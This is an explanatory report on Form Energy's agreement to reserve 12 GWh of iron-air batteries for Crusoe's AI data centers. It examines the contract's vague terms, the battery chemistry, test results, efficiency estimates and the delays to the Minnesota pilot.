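# Form Energy's agreement to supply Crusoe with 12 GWh of iron-air batteries for AI data centers

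## What Form Energy and Crusoe agreed

On 24 March 2026 Form Energy, an American battery maker, and Crusoe, an American developer of AI data centers, announced an agreement for Form to supply 12 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of iron-air batteries, starting in 2027. An iron-air battery discharges by turning iron into rust with oxygen from the air, and charges by turning the rust back into iron. Form designs its batteries to discharge for up to 100 hours, while lithium-ion batteries, the dominant kind on the grid, usually last about four hours. Spector noted in *Crusoe taps not one but two novel battery technologies for AI buildout* that 12 GWh is more than any battery plant then on the grid could store.

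Form was founded in 2017. Its founders, according to MIT Energy Initiative's *Form Energy raises $750 million*, were the MIT professor Yet-Ming Chiang, William Woodford, Marco Ferrara, Ted Wiley and Mateo Jaramillo, the chief executive, who previously ran Tesla's energy storage business. The company worked out of public view until 2021. From the start it has aimed to build multi-day storage, which can discharge at full power for several days, so that wind and solar farms can supply customers through long spells of bad weather. Iron is cheap enough that storing that much energy might be profitable. Form's headquarters are in Somerville, Massachusetts, and its only factory is in Weirton, West Virginia, on the site of a former steel mill. When Crusoe signed, Form's first commercial installation was still under construction.

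Crusoe started in 2018 as a bitcoin miner, putting computers where energy was going to waste, such as oil fields that would otherwise have burned off their gas. In doing so, it learned to build rugged computing modules and line up its own suppliers. It later applied those skills to AI, and Converge Digest reported that it had sold the bitcoin business to work on AI alone. Its breakthrough came in 2025, when Oracle chose it to build the campus in Abilene, Texas, the flagship of Stargate, the data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Investors valued Crusoe at $2.8 billion in late 2024 and, according to *Crusoe raises $3.9bn at a $30.9bn valuation* (Dina, 2026), at $30.9 billion by September 2026. Form's customer therefore has money and a record of trying unusual power sources before its competitors do.

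### Power, energy and duration

The companies gave the size of the deal only in gigawatt-hours, which makes it look bigger than it is for some purposes. Power, measured in megawatts (MW), is how fast electricity flows. Energy, in megawatt-hours or gigawatt-hours, is how much flows in total, which is power multiplied by time. A battery's duration is the number of hours it can discharge at its full rated power. For these batteries:

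120 MW × 100 hours = 12,000 MWh = 12 GWh

Spector reported the 120 MW figure, which is consistent with Form's other systems. At that power, 12 GWh would last 100 hours. Form Energy (2026), in slides on the Minnesota House of Representatives' website, listed systems from 1.5 MW and 150 MWh to 300 MW and 30,000 MWh, all with the same 100-hour duration.

Each of the first two buildings that Crusoe delivered in Abilene uses about 100 MW. At that load, a little below their rated power of 120 MW, the fully charged batteries could run one building for about 120 hours, or five days. A campus of twelve such buildings would use 1.2 GW. The batteries could supply only a tenth of that, because they cannot discharge faster than 120 MW however much energy they hold. The other 1,080 MW would have to come from other sources from the start.

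Four-hour lithium-ion batteries storing the same 12 GWh would have a rated power of 3,000 MW. They could run the whole 1.2 GW campus, but only for ten hours. Running the campus for 100 hours on iron-air batteries alone would take 120 GWh, ten times what Crusoe reserved and well above the total of about 75 GWh that Form then had under agreement with all its customers.

The batteries' 120 MW is small compared with Crusoe's plans. Three days after the Form announcement, Crusoe announced another campus in Abilene, a 900 MW site for Microsoft. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Crusoe on Strategic Partnership with Tallgrass* (2025) describes a planned campus in Wyoming that would begin at 1.8 GW, fifteen times the power of the batteries. In October 2025, Crusoe (2025) put its pipeline of power projects at more than 45 GW. Much of that may never be built, but even a tenth of it would be more than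 37 times the power of the batteries.

### The announcement

The two companies announced what Crusoe (2026) called a "strategic capacity agreement" at CERAWeek, an annual energy conference in Houston. Crusoe has secured reserved volume, pricing and delivery terms for 12 GWh of batteries. Form will make all of them in Weirton and start deliveries in 2027. The rest of the announcement covers the companies' reasons for the agreement.

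Crusoe says it made the agreement as part of "Bring Your Own Capacity", its name for developing or securing power supply together with a data center instead of relying only on the existing grid. Crusoe wants to avoid waiting for a utility to upgrade its lines and build new plants, which may take years, and people nearby may suspect that they will pay for the work through their bills, which Crusoe also wants to avoid. The companies also tied the agreement to the Trump administration's call for data center developers to "build, bring, or buy" their power.

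pv magazine USA (2026) paraphrased this phrase as developing "power generation" alongside computing, but batteries don't generate power. Another source, such as a wind farm, a gas plant or the grid, has to charge them. They can provide capacity, the ability to supply power at the particular hours when power is short.

Cully Cavness, Crusoe's co-founder and president, said on stage in Houston that he expects the batteries to "solve those crunch moments", the few times of year when the grid is under most strain, and so free up more power for the rest of the year, Latitude Media reported. Suppose a utility could serve another 120 MW of data center load in all but 80 hours of the year. Without batteries, it might refuse the connection or make the developer wait for a new power plant. With them, the data center could run on stored energy during those 80 hours and recharge afterward. On this account,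 the data center stays connected to the grid, which fits the companies' claims that the approach supports utilities and makes the grid more reliable, but fits less well with the idea of a campus running on its own power.

Whether the job needs 100 hours depends on how long the crunches last. If each one is over in an evening, a lithium-ion battery could cover it. Jaramillo, whose company sells a 100-hour battery, told Fortune (2026) a month before the Crusoe deal that it takes 100 hours to provide "true, firm capacity", meaning power that a grid operator can count on whenever it needs it, whatever the weather. With less, he argued, developers would have to overbuild renewables and short-duration batteries. The announcement includes no site or grid analysis that would let an outsider check the claim for Crusoe's case.

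### A reservation or an order

Jaramillo told Spector that the deal reserves batteries and sets the terms for their eventual purchase. He said that Crusoe has many projects under way at once and "can choose where these first installations happen". Spector added that the batteries do not have to go to a single site, and that there is no indication that any will go to Abilene.

An "eventual" purchase is one that has not happened yet. That matters because companies use the word "agreement" for contracts of very different strength.

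A capacity agreement reserves a supplier's future output at set prices and delivery terms. It gives the customer a place in the queue and protection against price rises, and it gives the supplier evidence of demand to use when planning a factory or talking to investors. Some of these agreements oblige the customer to pay for the reserved output even if it never takes delivery. Others let the customer cancel and lose only a deposit, or nothing. Such a contract works much like an option, because the customer can wait to see whether the product performs and the price is still attractive before buying.

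In a firm order, the customer commits to buy a stated quantity, usually with a payment schedule and compensation if the supplier is late. A project contract ties the batteries to a chosen site, with a settled plan for connecting the system and a date by which it should be running. Some of Form's other deals resemble project contracts. In February 2026, the utility Xcel Energy announced a 300 MW, 30 GWh Form system to help supply a Google data center in Minnesota. A week before the Crusoe deal, Form announced a 10 MW system in the northwest of Ireland, which its partner expects to have running in 2029.

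What the companies have disclosed about the Crusoe deal matches a capacity agreement and goes no further. They have not published:

- the price, or any formula for setting it
- the sites, or whether the batteries would stand behind the meter (on the data center's own site, so that their power does not pass through the public grid) or elsewhere on a utility's network
- the delivery schedule after the first shipments in 2027
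- any deposit Crusoe has paid
- the penalties if Form delivers late or Crusoe cancels
- whether Crusoe has to buy any batteries at all

The last item would resolve the most uncertainty. If Crusoe must buy all 12 GWh, the agreement is effectively an order; otherwise, 12 GWh is the most that Form may sell it under these terms. Jaramillo's wording suggests that Crusoe has yet to make the purchases, but it does not rule out a binding commitment to make them.

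Crusoe probably had no site to name for the Form batteries. On the same day, Crusoe (2026) announced an expansion of its work with Redwood Materials, which builds storage from used electric car batteries, and that announcement included the location (Redwood's campus in Nevada) and the number of units (20 more modular data centers). A developer with dozens of possible projects has good reason to reserve equipment first and assign it later, especially from a supplier whose chief executive said he had sold out production through 2028. The missing site therefore isn't a sign of bad faith, but it does mean that much of the work, including permits and grid connections, may not have started.

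News reports variously described the deal as all three kinds of contract. Latitude Media wrote that Crusoe "would buy" the batteries. Spector wrote of a deal "to purchase" them, several paragraphs before giving Jaramillo's more careful version. Energy Connects' *Crusoe Buys Batteries That Last for Days to Power New Data Centers* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports a purchase in its headline but "an agreement to sell" in its first sentence, and notes that the companies did not disclose the terms. pv magazine USA wrote that Form "has agreed to deploy" the batteries, which implies installation work that the companies never mentioned. In Form's local newspaper, Howell's *Form Energy Signs Deal to Power AI Data Centers* (2026) called the deal a "project agreement" and counted it as the tenth project Form had announced. BEST Magazine (2026) stayed closest to the original with "capacity agreement",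 but its phrase "guaranteed access" is stronger than anything the companies are known to have promised each other.

Some news coverage also gave earlier dates than the companies did. The companies wrote that Form would deliver the batteries "starting in 2027", but Axios' *AI boom is catapulting batteries into mainstream* says it will deliver the 12 GWh "by 2027". Axios is almost certainly mistaken. Form was then expanding its factory's output from 15 MW to 50 MW, presumably per year, and at 50 MW a year Crusoe's 120 MW would take more than two years of the factory's entire output. Latitude Media expected Crusoe's projects to "come online in 2027", which is also more than the companies promised, since batteries that leave Weirton late in 2027 could easily start operating in 2028.

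The most skeptical reading came from the trade press. Energy-Storage.news' *Form Energy signs 12GWh agreement to supply multi-day iron-air batteries* (2026) called the deal a "supply agreement" but advised readers to treat it as prospective until the first projects are under way. It noted that other makers of non-lithium batteries had spent years collecting tentative multi-gigawatt-hour agreements with developers, with no further news after the first announcements. The warning is fair, though the comparison is not exact because Crusoe is much richer than most storage developers and is short of power now. That urgency may also make Crusoe lose patience if Form Energy runs late.

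### Evidence since March

The joint press release is decent evidence that a contract exists, because both companies put their names to it and a false figure would embarrass both. It is also evidence of what each wanted investors and officials to hear. It cannot show that money changed hands, that Crusoe is obliged to buy, or that the batteries will work as designed. Its statements about the future are only plans. For example, the companies wrote that they expected Form's pilot system in Minnesota to come online in 2026, but by October the date was 2027, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports on Form Energy's Iron-Air Batteries for Long-Duration Storage* (2026), a summary of that magazine's reporting.

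Later statements have repeated the deal without adding to it. *Form Energy Triples Commercial Sales and Scales Manufacturing to Meet Demand*, from the National Association of Manufacturers, an American trade group, says the companies "finalized" the capacity agreement in March, which may mean only that they signed it. Its wording for the amount and start date comes from the original announcement. When Form raised $750 million in August, it again named Crusoe among its new customers, and Energy-Storage.news, in *Iron-air US LDES startup Form Energy secures US$750 million*, restated the 12 GWh without giving a site or schedule.

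Mercom's *Form Energy Raises $750 Million to Scale Iron-Air Battery Production* lists Crusoe among the projects in Form's order backlog, which totals about 80 GWh of batteries under agreement but not yet delivered. The backlog therefore includes both batteries with a known destination and batteries that Crusoe has reserved but not yet assigned to a site.

Neither company appears to have named a site or reported a purchase under the agreement by early December 2026. The missing terms are most likely to appear in a prospectus, which a company must publish before it sells shares on a stock exchange and which must describe its most important contracts. In March both companies were talking about going public, and Axios thought Crusoe likely to do so within the year. Crusoe raised $3.9 billion privately in September. *Form Energy delays IPO to 2027* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported in October that Form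 had postponed its listing because it was struggling to interest investors. Its first deliveries to Crusoe may therefore be due before the terms become public.

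## How the iron-air battery works, and what laboratory tests show

An iron-air cell has an iron electrode and an air electrode, separated by an electrolyte, a liquid that carries ions but not electrons. The electrolyte is a concentrated solution of an alkali, typically potassium hydroxide, in water. During discharge, oxygen from outside enters the porous air electrode and reacts with water and electrons from the external circuit to form hydroxide ions (OH⁻). These ions move through the electrolyte to the iron electrode, where each iron atom binds two of them and releases two electrons. The electrons flow back through the circuit to the air electrode, powering the equipment connected to it.

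*Silicon and Iron as Resource-Efficient Anode Materials for Ambient-Temperature Metal-Air Batteries*, a review of research on such cells, gives the reaction at each electrode with its standard potential, a voltage relative to a common reference:

- Iron electrode: Fe + 2 OH⁻ → Fe(OH)₂ + 2 e⁻ (−0.88 V)
- Air electrode: ½ O₂ + H₂O + 2 e⁻ → 2 OH⁻ (+0.40 V)
- Whole cell: Fe + ½ O₂ + H₂O → Fe(OH)₂ (0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28 V)

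Charging runs both reactions backward. A current from outside turns the iron hydroxide back into iron, and oxygen leaves the cell as gas.

These equations also set a ceiling on how much a kilogram of iron can store. A kilogram contains 17.9 moles of iron atoms, each atom releases two electrons, and a mole of electrons carries 26.8 ampere-hours (Ah) of charge:

17.9 × 2 × 26.8 = about 960 Ah per kilogram

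At 1.28 V, a kilogram of iron has a theoretical storage limit of about 1,230 watt-hours (Wh). Critchley, in *100-hour LDES battery technologies from Form, Noon and Ore*, rounds this to 1,200 Wh and warns that real batteries never reach such limits. Slides by Form Energy (2022) equate 2 million tons of iron with half a terawatt-hour of batteries, or roughly 250 Wh per kilogram, a fifth of the limit. At that rate, Crusoe's 12 GWh would need about 48,000 tons of iron.

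How far Form discharges its iron is unclear. Yet-Ming Chiang, a co-founder, told the MIT Energy Initiative that the iron "becomes iron hydroxide", as in the equations above. But Form Energy's March 2026 slides for Minnesota legislators show magnetite (Fe₃O₄) turning into iron during charging. A cell that keeps discharging after the hydroxide stage produces magnetite and yields a third more charge per kilogram of iron, at a lower voltage. According to the review, most researchers stop at the hydroxide because iron that has oxidized further is harder to turn back into metal. Form may have simplified the chemistry in the slides for a lay audience.

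### Where the energy goes

The reactions at the air electrode are slow. The charger has to apply well over 1.28 V to drive them at a useful rate, and the cell delivers well under 1.28 V during discharge. Electrochemists call each gap an overpotential. The energy lost to these overpotentials becomes heat.

Some of the charging current makes hydrogen instead of iron. The review gives a standard potential of −0.83 V for splitting water into hydrogen at the iron electrode, slightly less negative than the −0.88 V for turning iron hydroxide back into iron. Any voltage that can recharge the iron can therefore also split water. The cell doesn't recover the electrons that go into hydrogen when it discharges, and it also loses water, so it can dry out if nobody tops it up. Form's designs allow for both the hydrogen and the water loss. *Breakthrough Low-Cost, Multi-Day Energy Storage* (Jackson, Wilson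 and Adamson, 2024), a presentation by Form staff, shows a water treatment unit on each site and an exhaust system connected to the battery modules.

The voltage and charge losses multiply. In an invented but plausible example, a cell that charges at 1.7 V and discharges at 0.8 V would return 47% of the energy even if it lost no charge. If 15% of the charge went into producing hydrogen, it would return 40%. Fans, pumps, heaters and the inverters that connect the battery to the grid reduce the figure further.

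A charged cell also loses energy while idle, through self-discharge. Iron reacts with water in the electrolyte to form the same hydroxide as in normal discharge, but the electrons produce hydrogen on the iron's surface instead of flowing through the circuit. The review says that iron corrodes slowly in strong alkali compared with silicon, but silicon corrodes so fast there that the comparison doesn't show that iron's losses are small. For a battery that may sit charged for months until a cold spell, self-discharge could matter as much as the losses in charging.

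### Known faults and their remedies

Iron hydroxide conducts electricity poorly and hardly dissolves, so it settles on the iron as an insulating layer. Once the layer covers the surface, the metal underneath stops reacting. The usable charge therefore depends more on the iron's surface area than on its weight, so a flat sheet of iron makes a very bad electrode. Researchers increase the surface area by pressing iron powder into porous plates, baking the powder until the grains fuse, or using particles a few dozen nanometers across. The low solubility also helps prevent dendrites, metal needles that can short-circuit a cell. Dendrites can grow in zinc-air cells when dissolved metal settles in the wrong place, but researchers have rarely seen them with iron.

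The review's favored additive is bismuth sulfide, at 4 to 10% of the electrode's weight. It breaks down into bismuth, which makes it harder for hydrogen to form, and sulfide, which turns part of the insulating layer into conductive iron sulfide. Bismuth should also slow self-discharge, which depends on the same hydrogen reaction.

Carbon dioxide enters the cell with the air and reacts with hydroxide ions in the electrolyte to form carbonate, which leaves fewer ions to carry the current. *Modeling Nucleation and Growth of Zinc Oxide During Discharge* (2016), which tested a computer model against a commercial zinc-air button cell, found that carbon dioxide limited the cell's life, and suggested filters or a neutral electrolyte. Form's cells also use an alkaline electrolyte and would have the same problem. Filtering the air may be a simple fix, but less so if the filters must last 20 years or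 be replaced thousands of times across a site.

The air electrode wears out partly because discharging and charging place conflicting demands on it. During discharge, it has to be porous and partly dry so that oxygen can get in. During charging, oxygen forms inside those pores at a voltage that damages many electrode materials. Form avoids this conflict by using one electrode to take in air during discharge and another to release oxygen during charging. This adds a part to the cell but lets Form design each electrode for one function. In 2020, Form also bought NantEnergy, a zinc-air battery company, to improve its air electrodes, according to *How Iron-Air Batteries Work (And Why They Matter)* (Ferrell, 2026).

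### From nickel-iron to iron-air

The iron electrode is much older than Form. *The Synergistic Effect of MoS2 and NiS on the Electrical Properties* dates the nickel-iron battery, which Thomas Edison helped invent, to 1901. The battery is known for its durability, and *Nickel-iron layered double hydroxides for an improved Ni/Fe hybrid battery-electrolyser* puts its life at 2,000 to 5,000 cycles and its efficiency at 65 to 70%. Nickel is expensive, and replacing the nickel electrode with an air electrode removes that cost but, judging by the figures for iron-air cells, also makes the battery considerably less efficient.

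Work on iron electrodes for iron-air cells goes back to about 1970. In its March 2026 slides, Form calls the iron electrode's durability "proven" and cites the nickel-iron battery as evidence. That is reasonable evidence that the iron electrode is durable, but not that the air electrode is, because nickel-iron batteries don't have an air electrode.

Iron electrodes in laboratory experiments also store much less charge than the theoretical maximum. The review describes a design by Manohar and colleagues, who pressed iron powder, a polymer binder and bismuth sulfide onto a metal support. Electrodes of this type have stored up to 400 Ah per kilogram of iron, about 40% of the maximum, and lasted more than 1,200 full cycles. Yang and colleagues instead baked iron powder at 850 °C for 15 minutes, with no additives. Their electrode lasted 3,500 full cycles and returned 97% of the charge put into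 it, but it stored only 192 Ah per kilogram, leaving 80% of the iron unused.

Both results are for iron electrodes, not complete cells, and charge efficiency is higher than energy efficiency because it leaves out voltage losses. Figueredo-Rodriguez and colleagues built complete iron-air cells, with electrodes of iron oxide nanoparticles and carbon, and reported good performance over a little more than 20 deep cycles. Yang's electrode discharged in about an hour, so if charging took about as long, all 3,500 cycles would take about ten months. Form's cells discharge a hundred times more slowly, which should reduce voltage losses but allows far more time for corrosion during each cycle.

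A different kind of iron-air cell can be much more efficient. *Proton‐Mediated and Ir‐Catalyzed Iron/Iron‐Oxide Redox Kinetics* (Tang, Morey and colleagues, 2022) reports 82.9% efficiency over 250 hours for a cell that had a solid ceramic electrolyte, ran at 550 °C and used a catalyst containing iridium, one of the rarest metals. Form's cells, which use a water-based electrolyte, are unlikely to be that efficient.

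### The California module test

*Demonstrating an Aqueous Air-Breathing Energy Storage System for Multi-Day Resiliency* (Baldwin, Thompson and Vadivel, 2025) describes the best public test of Form's own hardware. All three work for Form, and the California Energy Commission, a state agency, helped pay for the project. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization that works closely with utilities, helped design the test, visited the laboratory and analyzed the data. Form ran the equipment in its own building in Berkeley and sent EPRI the measurements. The results are therefore much better evidence than a press release, though weaker than a test in someone else's laboratory. The work was originally planned for the University of California, Irvine, but Form and the commission moved it to save time and money.

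Form tested two modules from its Weirton factory, each designed as a stack of 30 cells about a meter tall. The published results for the first module cover only 23 active cells. Baldwin and colleagues scaled the module's targets down to match, but they don't explain what happened to the other seven cells.

| | First module | Second module |
|---|---|---|
| Active cells | 23 | 30 |
| Power | 2.14 kW | 2.81 kW |
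| Energy delivered | 257 kWh | 306 kWh |
| Discharge time | 117–126 hours | 108–110 hours |
| Charge time | 64 hours | 63 hours |

Both modules beat the 100-hour target, the test's main requirement. Form retired the first after six cycles because of repeated downtime, which it blamed partly on the test stand, including faulty sensors and lost airflow, and partly on manufacturing at Weirton. The replacement had better seals and went through four cycles, one of which compressed a year of grid fluctuations into a few weeks. Baldwin and colleagues count the first module's six cycles as six to twelve months of commercial use, based on the energy that passed through it, not its age.

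The modules also fell well short of the product Form was describing at the time. *Breakthrough Low-Cost, Multi-Day Energy Storage* (Jackson, 2025) lists a 30-cell module at about 4.5 kW and 450 kWh. The second test module delivered 62% of that power and 68% of that energy. Form calls it an early prototype and expects commercial modules to do better. Crusoe's 12 GWh would take about 27,000 modules (800,000 cells) at 450 kWh each, but about 39,000 modules (nearly 1.2 million cells) at the tested 306 kWh.

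### How efficient is it?

Form has not published the round-trip efficiency of these modules. Baldwin and colleagues mark the number as proprietary. They say only that it came within 0.5% of what Form expected, and that it is lower than lithium-ion's but higher than that of systems that store energy as hydrogen.

Other estimates of the battery's efficiency vary widely. Critchley reports that Form's own presentations from 2021 to 2023 gave 35 to 38%, and that the energy consultant Peter Kelly-Detwiler put it at around 40%. Jim McDowall, a battery storage consultant, has also heard 40%, and Ferrell treats that figure as settled. The market research firm Energy Solution Intelligence estimated 40 to 50% for iron-air batteries in general. Facilities Dive repeated that range, and Critchley's *Ore Energy's iron-air technology* (2026) gave it for a Dutch company with a similar battery. Energy-Storage.news'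 *Google bets big on 30GWh of Form Energy’s iron-air battery storage* (2026) gave 50 to 60% for Form's battery in one passage, without naming a source, and quoted the 40 to 50% estimate in another.

The best working figure for the battery's efficiency is about 40%. It draws on presentations by Form, the only source that clearly had access to measurements, and an improvement of a few points since 2023 would be unsurprising. No published test supports the 50 to 60% range. The figures may also differ partly because people measure efficiency at different points. The California test measured direct current at the module, before losses in the inverter, so the same battery would have a lower efficiency if measured at the grid connection.

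For Crusoe's 12 GWh, these differences amount to a lot of electricity:

| Round-trip efficiency | Electricity to charge | Lost | Charging time at 120 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 34.3 GWh | 22.3 GWh | 286 hours |
| 40% | 30 GWh | 18 GWh | 250 hours |
| 50% | 24 GWh | 12 GWh | 200 hours |
| 60% | 20 GWh | 8 GWh | 167 hours |

### Recharging and waiting

McDowall used the 40% figure to argue that efficiency "shouldn't be shrugged off". If a 100-hour battery takes 250 hours to charge, he reasoned, a complete cycle takes 350 hours, so the battery can complete only 25 cycles a year. At 70% efficiency, it could complete 36.

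McDowall's estimate assumes that the battery charges and discharges at the same power. The California modules charged in 63 or 64 hours, so the cells can charge much faster than that. But at 40% efficiency, charging all of Crusoe's batteries in 63 hours would take about 480 MW, four times their output, and would require paying for inverters and a grid connection of that size. Jackson and colleagues' 2024 design has a 3 to 4 MW inverter for each 2.5 MW block of batteries. If the inverter can charge at its full rating, Crusoe's batteries would take roughly 160 to 210 hours to charge. McDowall's estimate is therefore somewhat pessimistic for that design, but far less so than the laboratory charging time would suggest.

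Form doesn't plan to run its batteries that hard. Jackson and colleagues expect 8 to 13 full cycles a year, compared with about 365 for a lithium-ion battery. Baldwin and colleagues argue that lower efficiency matters less when a battery cycles so rarely. Xcel, the utility that chose Form's batteries for Google's data center in Minnesota, told Energy-Storage.news that efficiency is "extremely important", especially for batteries in frequent use, but that Form's larger-scale manufacturing had helped make the capital cost competitive. Christopher Rahn, a professor of mechanical engineering at Pennsylvania State University, told Facilities Dive that buyers of stationary batteries care mostly about the cost per kilowatt-hour.

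This seems right for the use that Crusoe has described. A 120 MW data center that had to run on batteries for 80 hours a year would draw 9.6 GWh from them. At 40% efficiency, charging them would take 24 GWh, of which 14.4 GWh would be lost. The data center uses about 1,050 GWh a year, so the loss would add only 1.4% to its consumption. If Crusoe instead cycled the batteries as often as possible to profit from daily price swings, the losses would be hard to justify.

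Recharging time is a bigger problem for Crusoe than the wasted energy. After the cold spell, the data center still needs 120 MW, so the charging power has to come on top of that. If the grid could spare another 30 MW, putting back 24 GWh would take 800 hours, or more than a month. If a second cold spell came before then, the batteries would still be partly empty.

McDowall pointed out that slow charging also makes self-discharge more important. He expects multi-day batteries to charge for only a few hours a day, after more efficient lithium-ion batteries have taken all the power they can. At four hours a day and 120 MW, filling Crusoe's batteries would take about two months, and the iron would be corroding the whole time. Nickel-iron batteries have the same iron electrode, and McDowall says they "self-discharge like crazy". He hoped that Form's design had solved the problem, perhaps by pumping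 the iron through the cell as a slurry, but Form's presentations show ordinary fixed electrodes.

Xcel's answer and the California results leave this question open. The California project measured power, energy, charge and discharge times, and efficiency, but published nothing on how much charge a full module loses while idle. If the loss were 10% a month, a figure used here only for illustration, a battery that was full in late spring would hold 73% of its charge three months later, enough for 73 hours at full power instead of 100. The operator could keep topping it up, using 2.5 units of electricity for each unit restored. Baldwin and colleagues describe storing energy in late spring for use in late summer, so Form presumably thinks the loss is tolerable. A published monthly loss figure would answer McDowall better than another efficiency estimate.

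### Fire tests

The evidence on fire safety is stronger. Lithium-ion cells can go into thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up reactions that release more heat until the cell burns and triggers the same process in neighboring cells. Form's electrolyte is mostly water and does not burn. In the California project, Form short-circuited its cells and drained the electrolyte from some of them. The short circuits warmed the cells by no more than about 5 °C.

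In December 2024 Form announced results from UL 9540A, a standard test of whether a battery goes into thermal runaway and how far the fire spreads. According to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion BESS from Fluence, iron-air batteries from Form Energy*, the tests included several kinds of short circuit and seven days of overcharging, and produced no fires, uncontrolled heating or dendrites. UL 9540A only records what happens and has no pass or fail result, although everything PE titled its article *Form Energy’s Iron-Air Battery Passes UL9540A Safety Testing*. Form tested single cells. Matthew Paiss, a battery fire expert at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, said that if a cell does not go into thermal runaway, whole modules and systems don't need to be tested.

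That holds for fires that start inside a cell and spread. Hydrogen is a separate hazard because these batteries release the flammable gas whenever they charge. The exhaust systems and gas controls in Form's designs have to keep it from building up, and tests of single cells provide little evidence of whether they will do so across thousands of enclosures. Other batteries with water-based electrolytes pose the same danger, and engineers know how to ventilate for it.

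### Twenty years of service

Form says its systems will last about 20 years. Ferrell reports that Form has tested more than 34,700 small cells, 6,200 full-size cells and 170 modules, some of them connected to the grid. Testing this many cells should help Form find defects that occur in one cell in a thousand, but the totals don't show how long each cell ran or how many failed.

Critchley also reports that Form's batteries have kept over 80% of their capacity after more than 1,000 cycles. Form must have used faster or shallower cycles than the commercial ones, as battery developers usually do. At 100 hours to discharge and 63 to charge, 1,000 full cycles would take more than 18 years, about twice as long as Form has existed. The result is still encouraging about wear from use, since 8 to 13 cycles a year would total only 160 to 260 over 20 years. If Crusoe's batteries did drop to 80% of their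 capacity, they would hold 9.6 GWh and run for 80 hours at full power.

The effects of age are harder to test than the effects of use. Carbonate builds up in the electrolyte, seals harden and iron corrodes even when the battery is idle, and running more cycles per month does not speed up those processes in proportion. Heat can speed up some of them. Canary Media's *Form Energy wins $450M to rust iron for multiday energy storage* described a Form test program, modeled on the car industry's, with long runs at high temperature and sudden temperature changes. The program was meant to collect enough data to support a warranty, without which customers would struggle to borrow cheaply against the batteries. But such tests can only speed up the kinds of failure that engineers anticipate.

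Connecting cells in series adds a further difficulty because they all carry the same current, so one weak cell can hold back its whole stack. A defect too rare to show up in 170 modules could also still affect many of the 27,000 or so that Crusoe might need. Jaramillo, Form's chief executive, said in Latitude Media's *Form’s first 100-hour batteries have hit the grid* that a company can't legitimately claim to understand its electrochemistry until it is making batteries at the relevant "scale, speed and quality". The first California module, which had 23 active cells and manufacturing faults, illustrates his point.

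## Field trials and first installations

Form is building its first commercial system in Cambridge, Minnesota, next to a gas plant that runs only when demand peaks. The customer is Great River Energy, a nonprofit that supplies 28 local electricity cooperatives and is the state's second-largest electric utility. When the two companies announced the project in May 2020, Form was still keeping its chemistry secret, so they called it only an "aqueous air battery system" (AltEnergyMag, 2020). It would store 150 MWh, enough to supply 1 MW for 150 hours. The planned power has since risen to 1.5 MW but the storage hasn't changed, so the battery would now last 100 hours at full power.

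The area suits this kind of test because it gets both polar vortexes and heat waves, as Energy-Storage.news' *Form Energy’s mystery battery chemistry* noted at the time. Great River Energy plans to study the battery for several years. Other utilities are waiting for the results. Evergy says in *Special Contemporary Issues*, a filing with Missouri regulators, that it is following the project.

### The completion date

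The expected date has moved again and again:

- **January 2023:** Great River Energy planned to install the battery that year, according to MPR News' *Xcel Energy to add iron-air battery system to store electricity in Becker* (2023).
- **February 2023:** Two weeks later, MPR News' *‘Rusty’ batteries could hold key to Minnesota's carbon-free power future* (2023) gave 2024.
- **After August 2023:** Northern States Power Company's *Late-Filed Exhibit NSP-20*, a filing by Xcel's Minnesota utility, gave 31 December 2024.
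- **August 2024:** Form and Great River Energy broke ground and aimed for late 2025, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Iron-air ‘multi-day’ energy storage startup Form Energy breaks ground*.
- **October 2025:** Form began delivering batteries to the site. Great River Energy reposted a Latitude Media story that expected full operation in 2026.
- **March 2026:** Form and Crusoe still expected 2026 when they announced their agreement.
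- **October 2026:** The date was 2027, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports on Form Energy's Iron-Air Batteries for Long-Duration Storage*.

In January 2023, Great River Energy's Cambridge battery was expected within a year. By October 2026, the expected date was 2027. That date comes second-hand from one magazine, but it is plausible given the earlier delays. The utility's own page, *Cambridge Energy Storage Project*, doesn't help confirm it, because in August 2026 the page still gave the end of 2025.

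The factory probably explains most of the delay up to 2025. Form could not install commercial batteries before it could make them, and Jaramillo told Latitude Media that the company had spent several years "becoming a manufacturing company". The last delay is harder to explain. If the Weirton factory could produce 15 MW of batteries a year, it could have made Cambridge's 1.5 MW in about five weeks. Either it was producing far less than that, or something went wrong after the batteries left the factory, such as faults in the first units or trouble connecting them. The cause matters to Crusoe because a slow factory would delay its batteries, while faults in the field would also cast doubt on how well they work.

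### The first winter

In March 2026 a Form spokesperson gave Energy-Storage.news the first field results. The spokesperson said Form had shipped, installed and operated its first commercial system in Cambridge in the last quarter of 2025, and had demonstrated "essential iron-air battery functionality" in sub-zero winter weather. Form had also "validated more than 100 hours of continuous discharge at nameplate power" (rated power) "in a fully fielded system", the spokesperson said.

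Form may well mean that the battery ran for 100 hours in the freezing cold, but these statements don't establish that. "Essential functionality" could mean much less than a full 100-hour discharge, and the spokesperson gave neither the date of the long discharge nor the temperature during it.

The size of the system is also unclear. If all 1.5 MW had discharged for 100 hours, it would have delivered the project's full 150 MWh, and a 2027 online date would be odd. More likely, Form ran only the part it had installed, at that part's rated power. This would also explain why Energy-Storage.news reported in March that Form had begun operating the pilot.

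The 100-hour result is believable, because both modules in the California laboratory test ran for longer. If Form has described it correctly, it is an advance on that test, because a field system also needs inverters, a water supply and control software to keep working outdoors for more than four days. However, Form gave no figures for efficiency, interruptions or energy delivered. Confirmation from Great River Energy would be stronger evidence than another statement from Form, because the utility does not sell batteries.

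Form's design for Xcel is meant to work from −40 to 122 °F (−40 to 50 °C), but a Minnesota winter tests only the lower end of that range. A trial in extreme heat would be at least as useful to Crusoe, whose best-known campus is in Texas.

### Xcel's two demonstrations

Xcel planned two larger systems, each of 10 MW and 1,000 MWh, at coal plants it is retiring: Sherco in Becker, Minnesota, and Comanche in Pueblo, Colorado. In January 2023, the Star Tribune's *Xcel Energy plans to install battery in Becker to store electricity* reported that both could be running as early as 2025.

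Minnesota regulators approved the Sherco battery in July 2023. At the time, Xcel expected to start construction in the third quarter of 2024 and finish by the end of 2025, Utility Dive reported. Xcel kept the cost confidential, but one of its lawyers told the regulators that the project would add about 30 cents a month to household bills over ten years. The regulators capped the cost, with an exception for overruns that Xcel could show were prudent and beyond its control. Xcel wanted to learn how to use such a battery during outages, power-line congestion, and long spells of little wind and sun.

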